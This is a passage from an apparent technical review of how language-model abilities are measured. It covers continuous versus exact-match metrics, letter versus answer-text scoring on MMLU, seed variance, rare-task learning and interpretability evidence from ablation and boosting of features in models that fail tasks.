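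The direct method nearly always gave better results. One exception was the 80-million-parameter model, which predicted the last words of sentences best when the prompt included an instruction. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from continuing a text. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge.

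Hu and Frank borrowed an idea from developmental psychology to explain such failures. Young children may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't hold back a response, even when they have the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that task demands reduced performance more in smaller models.

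Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one comparison, models either wrote the missing digits in a pattern or chose them from a list. A model that cannot do the task will almost never write the right digits, but it will sometimes pick them from a list by chance. Small models would therefore score higher when choosing from a list even if they had no hidden ability.

The grammar test doesn't have this flaw, because guessing gives 50% under both methods. The gap on this test was also smaller for larger models, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and barely visible in two of the families. The training of a 7-billion-parameter model provides better evidence. Early in training, its accuracy at choosing the digits from a list rose more steeply than its accuracy at writing them, and guessing can't explain a rise in accuracy.

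An easier method can also make a model seem to do something it doesn't. Hu and Frank asked how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but many people say $3 at first. On problems of this kind, small models gave correct answers a slightly higher probability than intuitive ones, which counted as success when those were the only two options. But they gave other, stranger answers a higher probability than either. The small models probably had no tendency towards the intuitive answer to overcome.

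More recent work complicates the advice to measure probabilities directly. Some of the larger models in Pasternak's 2026 study did much better when they compared two sentences in the prompt than when he compared the sentences' probabilities. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time. Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce bold type or capitals for emphasis unless asked, which makes the probabilities of such sentences less informative. When he replaced the bold type and capitals with random symbols, comparing probabilities still beat chance in all 17 models, but its accuracy generally fell more than that of the direct comparisons. A low probability for unusual text may therefore reflect the style more than the rule under test.

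### Whether a probability is behaviour

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's probabilities and answers don't match. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. People can often correct a mistake given more time, but a model's weights and prompt fully determine its next-token probabilities. Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence may lie in the probabilities it gives to strings, and that its answers to questions are performance, which can fall short of that competence.

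Both methods measure outputs, however, and neither is obviously the true measure. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether a model's answers about language predict its own string probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, and found no sign of this across 21 open models. Pasternak proposes that string probabilities test something like producing language and that questions test something like comprehension. If so, a small model that does well on one and badly on the other has a mixed result, and it would be arbitrary to call either one its real ability.

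Whether a probability counts as behaviour depends on how the model chooses its tokens. Many systems divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, a string's probability is the rate at which sampling produces it, a rate we could observe with enough samples. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens. In the report's first example, where the model preferred Sydney, it would write "Canberra" 34% of the time at a temperature of 1, 26% at 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.1. Greedy decoding would never produce "Canberra". Some systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which reduces a small probability to zero.

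Under greedy decoding, raising Canberra's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore does not change what a user sees if Sydney remains more likely. It still changes the model's output distribution, and it could affect the text after a small change to the prompt. Probabilities that depend on supplied text are further from the model's ordinary behaviour. The model in the 40-token example may finish the solution correctly 95% of the time when someone else has written all but the last token, but it would hardly ever reach that point by itself.

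## Absences that remain under continuous metrics

Replacing exact match with a continuous metric often shows that a small model was improving long before its score rose. In some experiments, though, the model's probabilities show no more sign of the ability than its answers do. These experiments are the best evidence that some absences are real, but it isn't always clear which ability is absent.

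### A turning point in the training loss

Developers can improve a model by adding parameters or training it on more text, so parameter count is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead compares models by their pre-training loss, the average negative log-probability per token of the training text. The researchers trained more than 30 models with the same tokenizer and architecture on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three long runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. Another 28 runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, used 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

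Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All 28 shorter runs stayed close to chance on these four.

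A small sample can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU. With 14,042 questions, a model that guesses will typically score within 0.4 percentage points of 25%, so even 26% would be distinguishable from guessing. On GSM8K, the metric could be the cause. The model writes out its reasoning but gets credit only if the final answer matches exactly, and the mirage paper's derivation predicts a late rise on such a task even if every step improves gradually.

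For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also calculated two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but until that point it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options the same probability. The early improvement therefore came from less confident guessing.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened when the mirage paper rescored LaMDA. One of the published Brier scores looks too good for such a small model, unless Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If they did, giving every option equal probability would score 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. This reading depends on a guess about how they calculated the score.

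Scores climb gradually after the turn at 2.2 rather than jumping. Extrapolation still fails, because a line drawn through the flat stretch before the turn predicts chance performance indefinitely. The value 2.2 does not apply to other models, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. The three long runs rose above chance at about the same loss, so the turn does not mark a minimum model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed more training than the shorter runs gave it, not more parameters.

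### Letters or answer text

MMLU questions usually come with options labelled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. To do well, a model has to favour the right answer and connect it to its letter. Du and colleagues' turning point might mark when their models learned to use the letters, and a continuous metric would not reveal whether it did. If a model can't connect answers to letters, the correct letter's share of the probability will stay at 25% on average, however much the model knows.

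An evaluator can avoid the answer letters by comparing the log-probabilities of the answers themselves, as in the Canberra example. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compares both methods on MMLU throughout the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Scoring the answer text gave a useful signal early in training, while the letter score stayed at chance until the model had read about 400 billion tokens, then rose and overtook the text score. The letter score alone would have shown the same pattern that Du and colleagues saw, even though the model was already choosing correct answers more often than chance when scored on the text.

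Gu and colleagues found a similar split among 15 finished models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance when scored on answer letters but above chance when scored on answer text. Stronger models did better with letters, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with text. In text scoring, a model sees one option at a time, so it can't sensibly judge "none of the above".

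The two methods also give different results for the open Pythia models. Du and colleagues could not use these models to study emergence on MMLU because, according to a public leaderboard, even the largest did not beat chance. Gu and colleagues cite the same leaderboard as an example of letter scoring that leaves weak models near chance. When they scored the answer text instead, they measured 31.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 37.7% for the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

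These scores do not prove that the models knew the material, because correct options may be more probable strings regardless of the question, as Holtzman and colleagues found on ARC Easy. Scoring the MMLU options without their questions would show how much of Pythia's 31.1% comes from this effect.

Du and colleagues' results partly answer the objection about letters. Like MMLU, their reading-comprehension benchmark, RACE, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and they prompted the models in a similar way on both, with worked examples. Their models improved on RACE from the start. They attribute this to RACE being easier, since the answer is in a passage the model has just read. If they also scored RACE by letters, their models could use letters well before they began to improve on MMLU, and the objection would be much weaker. Rescoring the MMLU checkpoints by answer text would test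 the objection more directly.

Among smaller models, the ability to answer by letter doesn't depend only on size. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) scored eight assistant models on the same questions by answer letter and by answer text. On ARC Easy, SmolLM2 (135 and 360 million parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion) scored at chance with letters. Four others did better with letters than with text, including Qwen2.5 with only 0.5 billion parameters.

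Two of the models that failed with letters chose mostly by position. Abbas and colleagues asked them to pick a correct answer over an invented one in HaluEval, a test of 2,000 pairs, and then reversed the order of the options.

| Model | Letters, correct answer first | Letters, correct answer second | Answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 97.5% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 18.8% | 80.2% | 54.5% |

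Both models score about 49% with letters, averaged over the two orders. With answer text, TinyLlama scores 54.5%, about four standard errors above chance, so it has a weak preference for correct answers that the letter format did not show. The 135-million-parameter model shows no such preference even with answer text.

The choice of answer format can reverse the apparent effect of a change to a model. When Abbas and colleagues stored the weights of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 at 4-bit precision, its HaluEval accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points when they scored the text of each answer by its average log-probability per token. It fell by 7.3 points when they scored the option letters instead and averaged over both orders of the options. Across all their models and tests, the two methods still disagreed after averaging over every order of the options, so a preference for one position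 explains only part of the difference. Using letters looks like a separate skill that develops on its own schedule, and Du and colleagues' result is much better evidence that this skill was absent than that exam knowledge was absent.

### One size, two outcomes

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size on the same addition task, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. The models wrote their answers backwards, with hints to keep track of position. At many sizes, the runs formed a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

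Exact match could exaggerate such a split. With independent errors on 40 digits, 90% accuracy per digit would give an exact match of 1.5%, and 98% would give 45%. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error based on the token that the model found hardest in each sum:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \ell_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test sums and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ when the earlier tokens are correct. An average over all tokens would hide a high loss on a single digit among dozens of easy ones. The hardest token's loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, yet the runs still formed two clusters. In a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the failed runs were more spread out on this measure, so the split was less clear.

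Zhao and colleagues distinguish the model size at which success first becomes possible from the size at which most runs succeed. The invented figures below show why these two sizes can be far apart. In them, each successful run scores 80% and each failed run scores 0%.

| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeds that succeed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
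| Average score over all seeds | 0% | 8% | 24% | 48% | 72% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The task is possible from size 2, but the most common score jumps only at size 8. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 63% chance of seeing both the size 2 and size 4 models fail, and could easily conclude that the task needs a model of size 8. The average score over all seeds and the share of seeds that succeed both rise much more gradually.

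In the real addition experiments, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Beyond that point, the share of runs that scored at least 20% and the average accuracy of those runs both grew gradually, even where the most common score jumped. In the counting task, adding width made success less likely over some range of sizes, while the successful runs kept getting better.

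A failed run is therefore weak evidence about other models of the same size. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, if all ten of ten seeds fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and if all 200 of 200 fail, it could be as high as 1.5%. The strongest evidence for a limit on what a model can learn comes from the one-layer models in the counting task. They were nearly perfect at lengths like those in training, but none could count to twice that length at any width Zhao and colleagues tried.

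Training hundreds of full language models would cost too much, so the MMLU experiment started from the already trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each run reset the model's last attention layer and output matrix to random values, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. There were 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, all runs scored at least around 25%.

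The clusters at 10% also appeared in the negative log-likelihood. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, rejected a single peak with *p* below 0.001. The loss on the general training text had only one peak, so the split was specific to the task.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model rarely produced a valid choice. Zhao and colleagues describe the lower cluster as a failure of format. The log-likelihood doesn't remove this problem, because it also improves when a model learns that the next token should be a letter. Comparing the correct letter's share of the probability assigned to the four letters would show whether the clusters differed in more than format. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, so they show how models recover an ability after damage, which may differ from learning it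 the first time.

All the runs with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25% on the mixture with 10% MMLU. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but the larger models went through the training data five times and the smaller ones only twice.

Their grammar experiment avoids most of these difficulties. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test used sentences on which the rules disagree, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question begins with "Does", but the wrong rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

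With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%, and the split was again visible in the loss. The models that scored 0% had consistently learned the wrong rule, rather than failed to understand the format. With three layers, the scores formed a single cluster around 70%. These smaller models applied neither rule consistently, though someone looking only at the average might think they had most of the ability.

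### Rare tasks that small models forget

Chance can explain why one model fails where another of the same size succeeds, but it doesn't explain why success becomes more common with size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that tasks compete for a model's parameters, and that rare tasks lose in small models. They start from the usual scaling law for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

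$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

More data shrinks the last term but leaves the middle one unchanged. If a small model's middle term is greater than a larger model's last two terms combined, the small model can't catch up even with unlimited data. This assumes that the law still holds there, which Huang and colleagues admit it may not. The law also doesn't show what the small model fails to learn.

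To find out, they analysed a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once but has room for only $N$ features. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of feature $j$ to that task. Suppose that 95% of the examples come from one task and 5% from another, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features spends them all on the common task. It needs room for a fifth before it keeps anything from the rare one, although a network with a single feature could learn the most important part of the rare task if it trained on nothing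 else.

During training, this competition can produce a cycle of learning and forgetting. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Wide networks retain more because they have the spare capacity to learn the common tasks well, after which the gradients from those tasks become weak.

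They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, adding a task that the text was very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 arbitrary tokens and gave them either a hidden order, which the model had to use to compare two tokens, or a hidden rule for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They reserved half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for testing. The task appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples in every training batch to one example every ten batches.

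Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, as measured by both loss and accuracy on the reserved pairs. Huang and colleagues also used interventions to find the features that successful models relied on, such as the hidden order of the tokens, and then looked for those features in the other models. Larger models and models that saw the task more often acquired the features sooner, and models that had them usually did well on the test. A strict metric or an awkward question therefore can't fully explain the small models' failures.

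The evidence that small language models overwrite what they have learned is less direct. Models learned the comparison task less well when its examples arrived in groups with long gaps between them than when the same number arrived evenly. Huang and colleagues also looked at the neurons most involved in the task and compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. The cosine similarity was about 0.00 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.09. They interpret the higher figure as interference, but a positive similarity means that ordinary text was, on average, pushing those neurons slightly in the right direction. Any evidence of interference therefore has to come from the large swings from one batch to the next.

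A small model's failure to learn a rare task also doesn't mean that it can't learn it. Huang and colleagues suggest that supplying more examples may fix the failure with fewer resources than a larger model would need. They tested two artificial tasks, and they did not train any model for unusually long for its size, though developers of small models often do. Like Du and colleagues' turning point, their results concern what a model has learned from particular training data, which depends on more than its number of parameters.

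### A phase transition in decoded words

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in a single small model while its loss falls smoothly. The model has 3.6 million parameters and writes one character at a time. Hong and Hong trained it on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five seeds, and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of correctly spelled words began to rise sharply from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of misspelled words peaked around the same time and then fell sharply.

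They present this as a reply to the mirage argument, because average word length and their other statistics are continuous. But they calculated these statistics from generated text, mostly with greedy decoding, where a small change in probability can replace "yo" with "you" throughout the output. A word also counts as correct only if all its characters are right. Both thresholds are applied before the averaging, so if the mirage argument is right, we should expect a smooth loss alongside a sudden change in the words.

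Their main statistic has another problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their average. A ratio of 1 is what random, independent events would give if there were no limit on the count. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong read this exchange as a sign that the model had reorganised itself. Yet if each word is independently correct with probability $p$, the count follows a binomial distribution, and

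$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{average}} = \frac{21\,p(1-p)}{21\,p} = 1-p$$

For incorrect words, the same calculation gives $p$. As the share of correct words grows from 5% to 80%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.20 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.80. Better spelling alone is therefore enough to produce the exchange. A temporary drop in spelling accuracy could also explain why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition.

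Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one architecture and one small dataset, that other decoding methods might shift the transition, and that they did not connect the transition to any change inside the model. They also tested only one model size, so their results can't show whether an ability depends on scale.

### Which mirage claims the results damage

The experiments bear in different ways on the three claims in the mirage argument.

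| Study | Abilities develop gradually | Researchers could have predicted them | Small models already have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Weakened by the bend in the curve, though the climb after it is gradual | Damaged for forecasts from the flat stretch | Damaged for choosing the right letter, uncertain for exam knowledge |
| Zhao and colleagues | Damaged for individual runs, but the chance of success mostly changes gradually | Damaged for forecasts from one run per size | Damaged for the runs that failed |
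| Huang and colleagues | Little affected | Little affected, since utility predicts which tasks a small model will miss | Damaged for rare tasks |
| Hong and Hong | Not damaged | Not damaged | Not damaged |

These results count most against the claim that small models already have the ability. A six-layer model that always moves the wrong verb has not learned the right rule, whichever metric is used. Much the same is true of a 20-million-parameter model that lacks the features for a rare task. But the results don't support a general claim that models of a given size lack an ability, because a different seed, longer training or more examples might produce it.

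Averages still mostly change gradually. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the share of successful runs usually grows smoothly, even though each run tends to land in one of two clusters. The main exceptions are the first successful runs, which appear abruptly at three layers or two heads, and the accelerated emergence that remained when PassUntil measured very low success rates.

Prediction becomes harder but is still possible. A researcher would have to forecast both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs, and can't separate the two with only one model per size. For Du and colleagues' benchmarks, loss predicts the score well once some model has passed the turning point, but researchers can't predict that point from the earlier scores.

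## Circuits found in models that fail the task

Interpretability researchers sometimes find components that favour the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. Whether this means the model has an ability it never shows depends on how the researchers measured the internal signal and the behaviour. They often use probabilities to measure the internal signal but only the model's top answer to measure behaviour.

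### The wrong article before a planned word

To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". It has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, so the right choice depends on a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences like this to test whether Qwen3 models plan. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the planned word and to prepare a context that suits it.

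The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Each model's answer was its most probable next token. A model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the paper reports accuracy for the two articles separately. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" descriptions right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

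When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the small models usually continued with the intended noun. In a similar test, the number of dogs fell from five to one, and the model had to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Small models chose "are" but then gave the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". In both tests, the small models could work out the later word but did not use it to choose the word before it.

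Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for plans inside the models. A transcoder is an extra network that reproduces the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each token separately) from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either it directly raised the planned word's logit or that word appeared in half of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

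In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate other features that promote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also have planning features but often choose the wrong article. On sentences where these models failed to choose "an", multiplying the activations of their planning features by five greatly raised its probability. Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanism in these two models "nascent".

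A count in the appendix suggests that the models do not have a finished ability that is merely missing from their output. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer planning features active on the "an" sentences they got wrong than on those they got right, so a weak internal signal was at least part of the problem. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active, so by this definition they had little internal signal that could fail to show in their behaviour.

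Neither the main text nor the appendices give the ratio of the probabilities of "an" and "a" in the unaltered models. Without it, we can't tell whether the smallest models give "an" a higher probability before "accountant" than before "therapist". A large threshold offset could hide such a difference, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B on Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

Size alone also doesn't explain why some models always chose "a". These results all come from models trained as assistants. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models correctly chose "an" more often than the assistant models did, so the 1.7-billion-parameter base model must sometimes have chosen it.

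### An effect on probability is already a counterpart

Suppose a planning feature is active in a model that writes "a", and ablating the feature lowers the probability of "an" from 0.05 to 0.01. The model still writes "a", just as the answer stayed "Sydney" when an ablation lowered Canberra's logit. But the feature makes "an" five times as likely, so it already affects behaviour as measured by the output distribution, even though greedy decoding doesn't produce "an".

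Researchers identify a circuit by its effect on the model's output. If that effect is on a probability, and the circuit is active without their intervention, they can't also say that the circuit has no behavioural counterpart, because the effect they used to find it is one. They could still say this of a signal known only from a probe, since such a signal may be lost before it reaches the output.

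An ablation compares the model with an altered copy that nobody uses, but the effect should usually be detectable in the unaltered model too. If the feature is active before "accountant" and inactive before "therapist", the probability of "an" should be higher in the first case, unless other components cancel the difference. An evaluator can check this without intervening on the model.

Hanna and Ameisen ablated planning features only on sentences where the model chose the right article, and boosted them only where it chose the wrong one, so their experiments don't quite test the argument on failures. Ablation lowered the probability of "an" on the sentences that needed it, so planning features contribute when a model succeeds. The two smallest models never chose "an", so they had no successful "an" sentences for the ablation test. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' failures, the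 causal evidence comes entirely from boosting.

Ablating features on the failed sentences would help, but the change in probability would be a poor measure of the effect. In the invented figures below, the margin of "an" over "a" falls by 2 in every case, and no other tokens are available.

| Margin before and after | Probability of "an" before and after | Change in probability | Article under greedy decoding |
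|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +4 | 0.998, 0.982 | −0.016 | "an" both times |
| +1, −1 | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.46 | "an", then "a" |
| −3, −5 | 0.047, 0.007 | −0.041 | "a" both times |

When a model is confidently right or wrong, its probability is already close to 1 or 0, so the same change in the margin changes the probability much less. Hanna and Ameisen also found that on sentences that called for "a", neither ablating nor boosting the planning features changed the probability of "a" much. They take this as a sign that planning matters more when a model has to overcome its usual preference. They may be right, but if the models were already almost certain of "a", even a large change in the margin would barely have changed the probability.

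In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen instead judged an intervention by the text the models produced. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals Llama 3 8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

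They conclude that the information the probe found had little influence on the choice. This is well supported for the emitted animal, but a count of emitted animals would miss any rise in an animal's probability if another animal remained more probable.

### What boosting adds

Multiplying a feature's activation by five adds four times its normal contribution, while ablating the feature removes that contribution. If all later computation in the model responded proportionally, a boost that raised the margin by 4 would imply ablation lowers it by 1. Boosting would then show the feature's normal effect just as well as ablation does.

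However, later components may not respond in proportion to their input. Suppose a second feature promotes "an" only when its input is above 2, and the planning feature normally supplies 1. Ablating the planning feature changes nothing, because the second feature is already off. Boosting the planning feature raises the input to 5 and switches the second feature on. The boost reveals a connection that exists in the model but plays no part in its answer to this sentence.

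This could well happen in the Qwen3 models. The transcoder features stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the boost while holding all other features at their normal values, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The boost then lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the benefit must therefore pass through later features, which may be off when the model fails.

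The effect is at least specific to planning features, since boosting the same number of randomly chosen active features did not help. The experiments are good evidence that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models contain a connection from the planned word to the article, but much weaker evidence that this connection operates when the models write "a accountant".

The effect of a boost also depends on its size. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, they amplified three of the attention heads that retrieve the labels. With one set of labels, doubling the heads' output raised the margin of the right label by 0.40. Multiplying the output by four also raised the margin, but multiplying it by eight lowered the margin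 by 0.56.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a system that lets a language model store facts from conversations for later use. They amplified the features involved in storing and using facts and measured how many facts the system recalled.

| Multiplier | Recall, Qwen3-0.6B | Recall, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 83.8% |
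| 3 | 51.8% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 86.6% |

Mao and colleagues suggest a "resonance" at a multiplier of five for the larger model, but this describes the result without explaining it. These features would have seemed seriously harmful to someone who tried only five, and harmless or slightly useful to someone who tried only ten.

A safer approach is to keep the signal within the range the model produces by itself. Gao and Gao based the amount of internal signal they added to a model on how much that signal differed between two matched prompts. A boost of this size still doesn't show that the signal is active in a particular failure, but it is less likely to push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

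### Effects unrelated to the task

An ablation can lower the probability of the right answer simply by damaging the model, without removing anything specific to the task. To test whether their circuit was enough to label a sentence, Gao and Gao replaced the output of every attention head outside it at the last position of the prompt. When they used each head's average output on ordinary text, the margin of the right label fell from +1.13 to −0.79, and keeping a random set of heads, or none, gave almost the same result. That test alone would have made the circuit look useless, but when they used averages from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger version of the circuit kept about 60% of the margin.

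Some components matter for almost everything a model does. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia models learn to match a verb to its subject, as in "The guard near the doctors is" and "The guards near the doctors are". Replacing the output of the first feed-forward block at the subject with its average raised the loss on the correct verb by about 0.82. Doing the same to a block five layers later had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues left the first block out of their circuit because ablating it does so much general damage, although they think it may help to build the representation of grammatical number.

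An ablation's effect on probability is therefore a counterpart of the signal for a task only if it changes how the model distinguishes cases that call for different answers. For example, a feature that promotes articles in general will raise the probability of both "a" and "an". A feature that represents the planned noun should change the margin between them, in a direction that depends on the noun.

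Yao and colleagues' main measure, the agreement gap, meets this condition. For each sentence, they subtract the log-probability of the wrong verb form from that of the correct one, then average over singular and plural subjects. A constant preference for singular verbs cancels out of this average, as it does in other matched contrasts.

They applied this to a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and to ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Accuracy stayed below 2% up to training step 512 because the models always preferred singular verbs. Such a model would get 50% if each sentence were scored separately, so its result could be reported as either zero or chance.

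Like Qwen3-0.6B on the logic test, these early models always gave the same kind of answer, but their probabilities were different. The agreement gap at the earliest checkpoints was close to zero. Whether the subject was singular or plural hardly affected the probabilities, so the preference for singular verbs was not masking a good ranking.

A gap near zero also makes it hard to look for a circuit. Yao and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as

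$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}$$

where $G$ is the agreement gap. If $G$ is 0.02 and an ablation happens to change it to −0.01, the components appear to be 150% necessary. Yao and colleagues therefore left the earliest checkpoints out of their detailed ranking of attention heads. A measure of this kind becomes useful only once the behaviour is visible in the probabilities, so it can't identify a circuit that has no behavioural counterpart.

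### Circuits that a search can miss

Sometimes a model can do a task but the search for a circuit finds nothing. Mao and colleagues divided their memory system into three operations. The Write operation extracts facts from a conversation. Manage compares a new fact with a stored one and chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. Read answers a question from the stored facts.

For each operation, they took cases that a larger model had judged correct and traced which features contributed to the output. They then ablated the ten features that recurred most often, using cases they had held back. The causal gap compares the result with ablating random features from the same layers:

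$$\text{causal gap} = \left|\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\right|$$

Here $\overline{\Delta p}$ is the average change in the probability of the token that the unaltered model ranked first. The results for Qwen3-0.6B were as follows.

| Operation | Change after ablating circuit features | Change after ablating random features | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
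| Manage | −0.209 | +0.050 | 0.259 |
| Write | +0.008 | +0.004 | 0.004 |
| Read | +0.014 | +0.002 | 0.012 |

The model appears to have a circuit for managing memories, and it may also have circuits for writing and reading them, even though the gaps for Write and Read were near zero. Those gaps show only that the ten chosen features had little effect. The full system recalled 54% of facts and answered 34% of questions correctly with this model, so something in the model must produce the correct answers.

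A budget of ten features is a threshold too. When Mao and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 100, the gap for Write rose from 0.224 to 0.358 at 8 billion parameters but barely changed at 4 billion. They don't report this test for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose features were spread over ten layers. Their method also traces only the feed-forward blocks and holds the attention patterns fixed, so it could miss a circuit that works mainly by attending to the right words and copying them. That is a plausible way to answer a question from facts in the prompt.

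One result suggests that a larger budget might not have helped. In the full system, Mao and colleagues switched off enough Write and Read features to cover 80% of the traced contributions. Recall in the 0.6-billion-parameter model fell only from 54.0% to 53.6%. But doing the same in the 14-billion-parameter model raised recall from 92.2% to 96.8%, even though Write had shown a gap of 0.351 in the ten-feature test. Unchanged recall is therefore weak evidence that no circuit exists.

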